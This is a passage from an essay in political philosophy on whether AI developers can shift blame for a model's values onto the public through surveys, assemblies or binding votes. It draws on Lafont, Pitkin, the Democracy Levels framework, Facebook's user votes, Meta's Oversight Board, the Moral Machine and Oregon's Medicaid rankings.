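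Ancient Athens offers a precedent for representation without election. The political theorist Daniela Cammack reports that Athenian writers described councillors and judges, whom the city chose by lot, as acting *hyper* ("on behalf of") the people. Representation therefore doesn't require election by definition. But Cammack adds that we can infer that absent citizens were content to let others decide only if anyone who wanted to take part could have. Athenians could enter the lottery, and could also attend and vote in an open assembly. A survey company recruited the Americans whose votes shaped Anthropic's experimental constitution, and nobody else could take part.

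Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that following a random group's decision requires everyone else to defer blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the other party to decide as she would have, had she thought about the question with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin. People can delegate a decision without deferring blindly, even if they don't know the details. For example, someone who knows nothing about pensions can sensibly leave pension policy to a party that shares her values.

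Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, grants that a government of rotating, randomly selected groups might treat everyone as equals, with nobody dominating anybody else. Even so, she argues, citizens would be alienated from the laws, however good, if they could not tell whether they could accept the reasons behind them. Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020) quotes the abstract of an earlier article in which she argues that the general use of mini-publics to shape policy would make the democratic system as a whole less legitimate.

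One reply is that people could freely agree to be governed this way and later change their minds. Lafont attributes a similar view to Mansbridge and rejects it. Blind deference is still blind when people choose it, just as a country that authorises a dictator isn't a democracy merely because it may later revoke the authorisation.

Defenders of the lottery can also argue that the members of the assembly are people like us, so we can expect them to decide as we would. Lafont compares this idea of "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. Brown has a related worry about deliberative polls. Their inventor, James Fishkin, presents them as showing what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. If a poll did show this, there would be little reason for anyone else to think about the issue. A person can defer to an engineer about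 whether a bridge will stand without giving up her moral independence, but in Brown's view she can't hand over her moral judgment to a panel in the same way.

A sample's resemblance to the public can still give a citizen some reason to defer to it. Lafont accepts that a citizen can follow the majority without deferring blindly if her reason is that majority rule, under certain conditions, gives each person her way as often as possible. A good random sample will usually side with the majority, so the same reason might apply to the sample. Suppose that informed opinion would split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions. If a citizen is as likely as anyone else to be in the majority each time, she can expect the sample to decide as she would about 60 times. But if she belongs to a religious minority that is usually on the losing side, she may expect to agree with it only 20 times. Whether deference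 is blind therefore depends on who is deferring, because some people may have reason to distrust a sample that most people have some reason to trust.

Even if Landemore is right about assemblies that a state sets up, that would not show that a company can gain authority the same way, because a developer's survey lacks authorisation from elected institutions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen observes that all her modern cases, including those from France and Iceland, had that authorisation and would probably have worked differently without it.

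### Why a mandate does not release the person who holds it

Even if the public really had authorised a developer, the developer would still have to answer for how it acted on that authority. Suppose a mayor wins an election on a promise to close a street to cars. After she closes it, ambulances take longer to reach the houses behind it, and a man dies. The people who voted for the closure can't complain that it was undemocratic, but they can still ask whether the mayor talked to the ambulance service, and she can't answer by pointing to their votes.

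Authorisation and accountability normally go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes them as the two dimensions of formal representation in Pitkin's account. Authorisation is how representatives obtain their position, and an election is supposed both to give them that position and to let voters judge how they used it. According to an earlier version of the entry, Pitkin also thinks representatives must act in ways that protect people's capacity to authorise them and hold them to account. On that view, a mandate does not excuse representatives from explaining themselves.

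Brown adds that elections are a weak check, since voters often know little about who did what, and that criminal law and rules on access to information are now the main ways of holding officials to account. Officials also arguably owe an explanation to people who never voted for them but are seriously affected by their decisions. If the same applies to a developer with a mandate, it owes an explanation to the pensioners who received the consultant's letters, whether or not any of them took part in the survey.

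Even Hobbes does not clearly release the representative from moral blame. An agreement may bind the person who authorises a representative without making her guilty of everything the representative does. On Pitkin's reading, Hobbes holds people morally responsible for what they will, not for what the sovereign wills in their name. If the sovereign orders a subject to break God's law, the sovereign is responsible for the subject's act.

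Hobbes does excuse an actor who breaks the law of nature at the author's command, provided the actor had already promised to obey. This comes closest in the chapter to a complete transfer of responsibility, but many people would now reject it, since we blame soldiers who carry out plainly criminal orders even though they swore to obey. The excuse also would not cover the developers' exercises. OpenAI had not promised to obey its participants, who gave it opinions rather than commands.

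Authorisation can nevertheless make someone else responsible too. If a client tells her solicitor to hide a damp problem from the buyer of her house, and he does, both have deceived the buyer. Similarly, if people knowingly authorised a developer to allow manipulative letters, they would share the blame for them, but the developer would be no less to blame, and people who hadn't given the authorisation would not be responsible.

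### Whether a developer needs the public's authority

Many recent writers on AI accept that someone other than the developer should have a say in a model's values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that, because people disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles they could endorse despite their differences, rather than find the true morality and build it in. On this view, a fair procedure for choosing principles is attractive because the developer doesn't need to know who is right.

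In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Gabriel, criticise most training methods for making models comply with policies written by companies or with what individual users seem to prefer. They argue that the choice of principles for a constitution or model spec gets too little public input or scrutiny. They recommend law as a source of values because, in a democracy, it ideally comes from open and accountable processes that a political community recognises as legitimate. They see law as a minimum standard that other approaches could supplement.

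One proposal in legal scholarship would have the public help draft an AI constitution and would require developers to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the country. Its appeal is that the authority would come from a political community whose members already make laws together and have to live with them. OpenAI's participants, by contrast, were spread over many countries and had no common institutions through which they could authorise anyone.

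Authority over a model's rules might not be enough either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for collective decisions at every stage of building an AI system, starting with whether to build it for a given purpose at all and including the choice of data, the labelling and the training objectives. It also proposes that the public help decide how much weight each group's preferences get, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override the public. By this standard, people who choose between two rules for a campaign-writing chatbot have not authorised the chatbot, because they may have preferred that nobody build it and the survey gave them no way to say so.

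The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes the opposite side in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that calls for wider participation do not answer a real demand for legitimation, and that such participation duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that can create new injustices. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

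His objection has some force against the idea that a chatbot's values need the same kind of authority as laws. The state can imprison people who ignore its rules, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually stop using it or choose another. A person who picks a chatbot because its answers suit her values may even have better reason to expect to agree with it than someone who defers to a survey. Lafont herself demands justification partly because political decisions coerce people. But the pensioners did not choose the chatbot that wrote their letters, and they could not avoid its effects by switching to another.

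A developer that hopes to transfer responsibility has a problem whether or not its choice of values needs public authority. If the choice does need it, a survey designed by the developer is a poor way to get it. If it does not, the developer is free to choose, but it acts in its own name, as other companies do when they design a product, and cannot point to anyone else who authorised the choice.

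Even legitimate authority would not make the chosen values good. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) value democratic legitimacy but distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Majorities have often endorsed discrimination that violated their own moral principles. Kazeev and Phan would therefore have developers train models to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever people prefer, and let values vary only within those limits. They also doubt that preference data is very democratic in practice, since a model trained on it follows the preferences of the people who happened to be paid to annotate it.

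Their distinction matters for blame. Suppose a properly constituted assembly allows a chatbot to write letters that frighten pensioners. A developer that follows the assembly has not taken anyone's authority, but it has still built something that it knows will deceive people. The pensioners would object mainly to the deception, rather than to who had the right to decide.

### Consultation as a duty

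Despite these objections, developers may still have a more modest duty to consult the people their choices affect, even though consulting people does not mean they have authorised those choices. In many countries, an employer must consult its staff before making large numbers of them redundant. This consultation does not mean the staff have authorised the redundancies, but if the employer never consults them, they have a complaint even if the redundancies were the right decision.

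Lafont's work suggests one basis for such a duty. She imagines a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother is sure he is wrong and can enforce the rule, but she still owes him reasons that take his views seriously, so that he can accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. By engaging with him, she also risks finding out that she is mistaken, as might happen if they were arguing about a vegan diet. Lafont is writing about citizens and the laws they impose on each other, but a company whose product reaches millions of people has power over them too, and it seems reasonable to expect it to hear their objections before it settles a contested rule.

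If developers have a duty to consult the public, one that consults properly has met it and can't be blamed for imposing its values without asking anyone. When two developers adopt the same bad rule, the one that consulted nobody can therefore deserve more blame, because it also failed in that duty. Consulting reduces the developer's blame without transferring any to the public, because meeting a duty to someone doesn't place that duty on them.

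How much blame consultation removes depends on how well the developer does it. The participants must include people the decision is likely to affect, and they must understand what they are judging. A survey of adults who already discuss AI with their friends would do little to answer a complaint from pensioners who have never used it. The company must also be willing to change its mind, though it need not always do so. Brown describes citizen panels whose organisers got lawmakers to agree to either adopt the recommendations or publicly explain why not. OpenAI partly met this standard when it gave reasons for refusing to allow tailored political messages. Its claim to have consulted people about erotica is weaker, because it already intended to relax that rule when it asked them.

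## Giving the public a binding decision

Anthropic and OpenAI could both ignore what their participants told them. Suppose a developer instead signs a contract that lets an assembly of 100 citizens decide whether its chatbot may write tailored political messages, and the developer can't overrule them. Its staff argue against allowing the messages, but the assembly votes to allow them. The developer trains and releases the model accordingly, and the consultant uses it to write frightening letters to 50,000 pensioners. The developer can then say that it wanted a different rule but couldn't impose it.

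A binding public decision gives the developer a better excuse than any survey could, because the developer does not control the rule. The strength of that excuse depends on how much control the developer handed over and how carefully it did so.

### Six levels of public control

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. A democratic process here means a way of deciding together that treats participants as equals at some essential stage. The paper illustrates the framework with rules about AI persuasion.

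At the lowest level, L0, the developer alone writes the rules on persuasion. At L1, the public informs the decision. The developer chooses when and what to ask, the participants make recommendations, and the developer interprets them as it likes.

At L2, the participants produce a finished rule, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it. The developer must have set the procedure or the grounds for a veto beforehand. A developer that dislikes a proposal can simply ignore it at L1, but at L2 it must object on grounds it named before it knew what the participants would decide. If those grounds are broad and the developer lets a bad rule through, it shares the blame because it could have stopped the rule. If it can object only to rules that break the law, it has little more control than at L3.

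L3 decisions are binding. The participants' rule on persuasion takes effect as written unless it is judged infeasible, for example for technical or legal reasons, under a process agreed beforehand. The participants must keep to the question they were given. The commitment can expire, for example after two years or when a model passes a particular test.

At L4 the developer also gives up the choice of when to ask. It promises to start a binding process whenever some condition occurs, such as a new model nearing release. At L5 the public controls the process itself, through several bodies that check one another and decide when and how to revisit the rules on persuasion.

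A company can be at different levels for different decisions, so the public might have a binding say over the model spec while the company keeps a veto over releases. A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that moves up the scale may bind itself to a poor decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative.

The framework draws on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which also shift power and responsibility from one party to another. The comparison is useful, but the two cases differ when something goes wrong. A company that sells a self-driving system can test it, recall it and pay for the damage. We can blame the members of a citizens' assembly if they voted carelessly, but by then the assembly has disbanded, and its members can't correct the model and have no money to compensate the pensioners. A binding decision can therefore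 shift some of the blame for a rule, but much less of the liability or the duty to put things right.

The best-known exercises rank low by this standard. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an experimental Anthropic model. Ovadya and colleagues place it at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had settled beforehand how it would remove duplicates, reword the statements, and accept or reject the result, and L3 with a binding commitment to adopt the result. Anthropic used one of the principles to train a model it released, but it had not promised to use any.

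### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook once promised its users something that looked like L4. In February 2009 Facebook (2009) invited them to review, comment and vote on the documents that govern the service. A proposal that attracted more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part. At the time this meant 52.5 million of 175 million users, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?*

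Facebook held three votes. In April 2009, about 75% of voters supported the company's new terms, according to *Facebook Gets Ready to Adopt Terms of Service* (2009) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group that also supported the terms. The site had grown by then, and a binding result would have required 60 million votes, far more than Facebook received. The company's general counsel talked of lowering the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. But when Facebook (2012) announced the next vote, the threshold was still 30% of users, and the site had more than 900 million of them.

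In that vote, in June 2012, about 297,883 of the 342,632 participants (87%) chose to keep the existing documents over Facebook's proposed changes. Facebook said in a statement, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, that the result was advisory because turnout was below 30%, and that it would adopt its changes that day.

In November Facebook announced that it would abolish the votes, as DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reported. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), by the news agency AFP, quoted the company's explanation that the system had encouraged the quantity of comments over their quality. Users then had seven days to vote on new documents that would end voting. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them, or 88%, wanted to keep the old documents. The other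 79,731 supported the changes, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). A binding result would have needed about 300 million votes, but turnout was just under 0.07%. *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* (Weiss, 2012) concluded that Facebook could now change its policies as it saw fit.

A turnout condition makes sense because without one, fewer than one user in a thousand could have set the terms for everyone else, and people who vote on a privacy policy may not be typical. But Facebook's condition also returned the decision to the company whenever turnout was low, even if everyone who voted was against the company. Facebook could instead have kept the old documents in force until enough people voted, or asked a random sample of users to decide.

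Facebook remained as responsible for its new policies as if it had never held the vote, and the users who didn't vote do not share that responsibility. Schrage says that the company had told them about the vote by email and in their news feeds, but ignoring an email is not agreeing to what it proposes, and a user who expected turnout to fall hundreds of millions short had little reason to think her vote would matter. It would make even less sense to hold the voters responsible for changes that most of them opposed.

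As early as 2009, according to ITPro, researchers called the process "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism. That may judge Facebook's motives too harshly, since it publicly offered to obey its users and could not have been certain that they would never reach the threshold. By December 2012, though, it had seen two votes fall far short. A company gives up hardly any control when it promises to obey only if a condition is met and can be almost sure that it won't be. Facebook also kept the power to propose an end to the votes, which the public would share or hold at L5.

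### Meta's Oversight Board and Community Forums

Facebook's owner, Meta, later gave up more control, though to an Oversight Board of outside lawyers, former policymakers and civil society representatives rather than to its users. The Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, and Ovadya and colleagues put these rulings at L4. It also advises Meta on its policies, but Meta need not follow the advice, so they put this advisory role at L1.

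Suppose the Board orders Meta to restore a post that Meta's staff believe will provoke an attack, and the attack happens. Meta can say that it warned the Board, lost the argument and had to comply. The Board's members had the power to decide, knew of the warning and had time to consider it. Most of the blame would seem to fall on them, and Meta deserves less than if it had restored the post on its own initiative. This is about as close as a company is likely to come to transferring responsibility for a decision.

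If the fault lies instead in a policy that lets thousands of such posts stay up, Meta has no such excuse, because it could have changed the policy whatever the Board advised. A model spec is more like the policy than the post, because it governs a chatbot's behaviour in millions of conversations. The power to set policy, which Meta kept, therefore matters more for an AI model's values than the power to decide on single posts.

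Meta has given binding power to a panel of experts, its Oversight Board, and asked the public only for advice. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta did not design the Board to be representative, and Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, notes that it has no direct connection to the platform's users. Meta has sought ordinary people's views through Community Forums, in which large groups deliberate online. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes a 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality that involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants and dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums on AI at L1 because they only inform Meta's decisions.

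### What the developer still decides

The developer whose assembly allowed tailored messages made most of the other decisions that led to the pensioners' letters, even though it was operating at L3. It built a chatbot that can write persuasively in anyone's voice. It also chose the question, and because it asked only whether the chatbot may write tailored messages, the assembly could not answer "only once you can detect fraud".

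The developer will probably also have a large say in what is feasible, because few others understand the model well enough to judge. Suppose the assembly had allowed tailored messages only if they contained no false claims. The developer might honestly conclude that it could not train a model to follow this rule reliably. It might also reach that conclusion because the training would be expensive, and the assembly would find it hard to tell which was the reason.

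Once the rule is in place, the developer trains the model, and the quality of that training affects how well the model can tell an appeal to a pensioner's interests from an invented threat to her income. After release, the developer is the one that can notice 50,000 similar requests from the same account. The assembly permitted tailored messages but did not tell the developer to stop looking for fraud.

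Most importantly, the developer can usually decide not to release the model, so its claim that it had no choice is rarely entirely true. An assembly that decides how a chatbot should behave has not ordered anyone to sell it. If the developer believed the rule would lead to mass deception, it could have held the model back or left out the ability to write letters.

A defender of binding decisions could reply that this in effect gives the developer a veto. If the developer may withhold its product whenever it dislikes the result, its promise to the assembly means very little. The objection is fair when the developer merely dislikes the rule, and a promise gives it a reason to carry out even decisions it thinks are mistaken. But the developer also has a duty to the pensioners not to help anyone defraud them, and it cannot cancel that duty by making a promise to somebody else.

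The developer keeps less control at higher levels. At L4 it no longer chooses when the public decides, and at L5 it loses control of the process. If the public also decided which models to build and release, the developer would be much like a builder working from a client's drawings. We would still blame the builder if he built a staircase that he could see would collapse.

### The duties of a delegator

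Unless the law requires the developer to delegate the decision, the developer has also chosen to delegate it, and people who delegate remain responsible for how they do it. Parents who leave their daughter with a babysitter have to choose someone competent, tell him about her nut allergy, and come home if he calls to say she can't breathe. If they do all this and he feeds her peanuts anyway, the fault is his, but it is at least partly theirs if they hired a ten-year-old or forgot to mention the allergy.

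A developer that delegates a rule has a similar duty to choose people who can make it well. Ovadya and colleagues agree that people without expertise shouldn't make technical decisions, but argue that many decisions about AI depend on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled comparably complex questions with help from experts. They describe a hypothetical assembly in which 100 people in the United Kingdom spend 60 hours considering how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion. Even in this example, the organisers set the initial agenda and the government promises only to respond publicly.

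OpenAI's participants, by contrast, only ranked sample answers, so in one respect OpenAI acted more responsibly by refusing to be bound by them. If it had promised to follow their views on tailored political messages, it would have been more to blame for the consequences, because it would have given a serious decision to people it had not prepared to make it.

The developer must also tell the participants what it knows. Ovadya and colleagues judge an organisation that delegates partly by whether it gives the democratic process the critical context. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown that tailored letters work especially well on lonely people, and it kept this from the assembly. The members' ignorance would excuse them, at least if they had asked sensible questions, and the developer would be to blame for hiding the results and for much of what followed.

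The duty to step in is harder to reconcile with a binding decision. A developer that can always step in has not really bound itself. But if it gives up that power entirely, it can't prevent a disaster it might have foreseen, and its lack of control is a weak excuse because it chose to give up control. Similarly, a man who lends his car to a friend who has been drinking can't defend himself by saying he had promised not to ask for the keys back.

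A developer can reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance when it may intervene, either through the limited vetoes of L2 or through an L3 commitment that expires. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and that assemblies could later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Similarly, the citizens who allowed tailored messages could let the developer suspend their rule for two weeks if it found evidence of mass deception, and then judge whether the suspension was justified. The public would keep its authority over the rule, but the developer would lose its excuse if it saw the consultant's letters going out and did not suspend the rule.

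### An assembly independent of companies and governments

A developer that commissions an assembly can influence the result through its choice of participants, question and evidence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with the Taiwanese official Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI, rather than the wording of a model spec.

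The proposal responds to a problem of trust. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. But each company fears that its rivals will race ahead if it slows down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation of the companies and governments to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter who trusts the others will stay. Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than force. They need a way to check what the others are doing and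 a witness they all believe. If the companies bring in the evaluators and choose the risk thresholds, the evaluations can't reassure a rival. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might be more believable.

If the assembly is independent and the developer no longer picks the participants or the question, the convenors are responsible for those choices. The members also bear more responsibility for their decision, because the developer didn't steer it. If a law imposed the assembly's decision, the developer would not be delegating, so it could not be at fault for choosing its delegates badly. But it would still build, train, release and monitor the model, and would still have to tell the assembly about dangers that only it had seen. Similarly, a regulator's approval doesn't excuse a drug company that hid a side effect, even though the company didn't choose the regulator.

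Independence also makes it harder to give a decision any force. If an assembly answers to neither companies nor governments, its decision binds a developer only if the developer agrees to comply or a government compels it to. In an essay published the month before, Landemore proposed consulting the public worldwide in three stages: a quick consultation through existing chatbots, then live online deliberation, then local and national assemblies that feed into a global one. She accepts that no court could enforce the resulting AI constitution. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would work through reputation and what countries and companies stood to lose by refusing to cooperate. Such pressure can be strong, but a developer that gives in to it is still choosing to do so.

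Frazier would use money instead. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three AI constitutions from a pool of submissions, and only models that followed one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to turn down such lucrative work. But a developer could submit its own constitution to the pool, pick whichever of the three it liked best, or turn down the contracts. It would therefore still be partly responsible for its model's values.

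### Whether any AI developer has accepted a binding decision

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have let the public make a binding decision about its models' values. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, cites reports about Meta's internal guidelines as evidence that small groups still set such rules behind closed doors. Landemore notes that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the company's January 2026 constitution, consulting the model and a few outside experts but not the tens of millions of people who use the model.

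The companies' more recent commitments don't give the public a decision either. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body, which they will fund themselves, to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, which a government agency oversees, but the new body has no such oversight. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

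Ovadya and colleagues argue that it would often be in a company's interest to go further, because sharing power can harm it less than losing public trust or being forced to break up. They suggest that companies considering this ask whether a legitimate process might bring less criticism. They also see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it seriously affects outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid the effects. A rule on tailored political messages fits that description well.

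## When the public's preferences are wrong or reach people who had no say

Suppose a developer does everything its critics ask. It puts a question to a large and varied group of people and promises to follow their answer, but their answer is bad. Most of them want the chatbot to help landlords guess which applicants are likely to fall ill and miss the rent. The developer keeps its promise and trains the model to do this, and landlords use it to turn away people with cancer. When a newspaper finds out, the developer replies that it did what people wanted.

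### Justification, excuse and transfer

The developer could mean this as a justification, an excuse or a transfer. A developer who offers a justification claims that the act was right. Someone who smashes a car window on a hot day to free a baby damages another person's property but has nothing to apologise for. A developer who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but claims that it was reasonable to believe it right. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has harmed her patient, but we wouldn't blame her. A developer who claims a transfer says that someone else is responsible for the wrong, as the pharmacist is for the injection. Excusing one person doesn't always make another responsible. If damp had altered the label in a way nobody could have noticed, the nurse would have much the same excuse, and there might be no one to blame.

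Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, also separated doing wrong from deserving blame. It observed that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. It did not think manufacturers could program cars on that basis, because a court excuses the driver afterwards, in light of the particular circumstances, whereas a programmer writes a general rule in advance. The driver also has perhaps a second to choose, while a developer that runs a survey has months and so needs a better excuse.

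What people want sometimes justifies a decision. If a town can fund either a park or a swimming pool and most residents want the park, that is a good reason to build it, and perhaps the only one the council needs. Some choices about a chatbot are like this, such as how long its answers should be. But if most residents want the council to keep a Roma family out of the park, that doesn't make it right to exclude them. To justify its rule by what the public wants, the developer in the landlord case needs the rule to be more like choosing the park over the pool than like excluding the family.

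### What people wanted from a self-driving car

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, asked people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor saw a series of crashes with two possible outcomes and clicked on the one she preferred. In one crash, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The website varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character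 than the other, averaged over all the other factors.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing older ones. In a simple choice between a young group and an old one, this means visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also preferred to spare people of higher social status, such as executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues describe this effect as weaker than the preference for children, but clear.

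Both preferences were much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality also made a bigger distinction between high-status and low-status characters.

The German commission had already ruled out choices of this kind. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and names age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It doesn't name social status, but if a car may not weigh people's lives by their health, it presumably may not weigh them by their income either. In support, the commission cited a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on an aviation security law. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments.

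The public's preference for sparing the young isn't obviously wrong. A defender could say that everyone is young once, so a rule favoring the young treats people alike over a whole life, and that a child who dies loses more years than a pensioner does. But people who are already old when the rule is introduced would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it. Thoughtful people disagree about this, and a survey can't show who is right.

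Social status is different because a homeless man doesn't get a turn at being an executive, and having no home doesn't make his death less bad. The link with national inequality suggests that visitors were partly repeating how their own societies treat the poor. If a manufacturer programmed its cars to kill the homeless man because millions of clicks favoured it, those clicks would not justify the decision.

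*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) raises another problem with working out what an individual driver should do and then making that the rule for autonomous vehicles. If human drivers split as the website's visitors did, with three in four saving the younger person, an older pedestrian would survive about a quarter of these crashes. A fleet of cars that always followed the majority would kill her every time. Nobody on the website voted for that, because each visitor judged one crash at a time.

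### Etienne's case against ethics by vote

Researchers have tried to build a machine that follows the public's votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to model what the voters would prefer. When a self-driving car faces a new emergency, the system combines the votes predicted by these models, and the car takes the option that society, as represented by those voters, would consider least catastrophic.

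In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020), the French philosopher Hubert Etienne warns against using the experiment to decide what cars should do and against its whole approach to ethics. He went further in an abstract for a talk at Oxford, calling theories of computational social choice, which combine individual preferences by algorithm, a great danger for democracies.

Rigley's (2022) summary of *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* sets out Etienne's objections. The voters were disproportionately tech-savvy, and nobody can be sure that their clicks reflect what they believe is right. They reacted to the dilemmas instead of reasoning about them, and in Etienne's words, adding up "individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". The website also let them choose on morally irrelevant grounds such as gender and social status. People normally reason and argue about such questions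 instead of voting on them, and they have a right to their own opinion. Finally, Etienne thinks that because a car isn't a moral agent, the chain of moral responsibility breaks down if the car makes the ethical decision.

According to *A Category Mistake Benchmarking Ethical Decisions for AI Systems Using Moral Dilemmas* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Etienne also argues that such projects rely on social acceptability rather than fairness or rightness, and that people's opinions about the dilemmas can change. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* similarly describes the experiment as essentially a market survey of whether people will accept a dangerous technology. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Etienne, then a researcher at Facebook AI, complained of computational scientists who assume that a large dataset, even a badly built one, is worth more than a brilliant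 philosophical argument.

Etienne's point about uninformed beliefs is too strong as a general claim. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be right much more often than its individual members. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. People who share a prejudice also don't make independent mistakes, so with forty million decisions we can measure the prejudice very precisely without getting any closer to the truth. Etienne is therefore right about the homeless man, although he may be wrong about questions on which people's errors tend to cancel out.

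A large sample doesn't correct the designers' choices either. The Moral Machine didn't ask visitors whether the car should spare people of one race over another. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls leaving out race and ethnicity an ethical choice, and says that the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded. Leaving race out was surely right, but a designer who does so because the answers might be racist has already decided that some preferences shouldn't count. That designer can't then defend a preference for sparing executives by saying that it is what people want.

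The argument about the chain of responsibility is less convincing. The person who decided that the car should follow the votes can answer for the crash, even though the car can't. Under the German commission's tenth rule, as cars become automated, accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions, and the rule doesn't list people who express an opinion about how cars should behave.

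### The Moral Machine team's reply

The researchers who built the Moral Machine deny that they want the public to decide. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they reject the idea that "what is popular is always right". They say that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or give them to engineers to build into cars. Visitors chose to take part, the scenarios were simplified, and policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what the public wants. A member of the team told CNRS News that their role regarding the German rule on age was to show what people expect, not to question the ethical merits of the recommendation.

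The team thinks surveys still help experts. A policymaker who rejects a popular view learns from them that she will have to explain her decision and prepare for the reaction. Surveys can also break ties. The German commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The team finds it hard to follow both statements, and suggests that experts who are stuck like this could let citizens' preferences decide.

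This position is sensible, but the team has not always been so modest. In the accepted manuscript of the original paper, Awad and colleagues described machine ethics as an opportunity for a community to decide what it believes is right or wrong, and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A manufacturer could easily read that as permission to build in whatever the public prefers.

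They also have a practical argument for taking public opinion seriously. If people dislike the rules in self-driving cars, they won't buy the cars, and even good rules will save nobody. Suppose a new fleet would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, mostly by reducing drunk and drowsy driving, and only two deaths a year would depend on a rule about age. If people would refuse the cars without that rule, a government might be justified in allowing it. But the justification would be the thousand lives saved, and the government would need evidence that people would refuse. The survey didn't test this, because it asked people to click on pictures, not to decide whether to buy a car.

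### Oregon's survey and the value of a disabled life

Oregon put the public's answers into a formula, which goes further than the Moral Machine team recommends. In 1989 the state planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to about 120,000 more residents. To pay for this, it would stop covering the least valuable treatments, so an 11-member Health Services Commission had to rank treatments by value.

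The commission held public hearings, drew on community meetings around the state, and had a telephone survey carried out among about 1,000 residents. The respondents rated symptoms and limitations, such as needing a wheelchair or walker, on a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 100, good health. The commission used their ratings to estimate how much good each treatment did. In simplified form:

benefit = expected quality of life with treatment − expected quality of life without it

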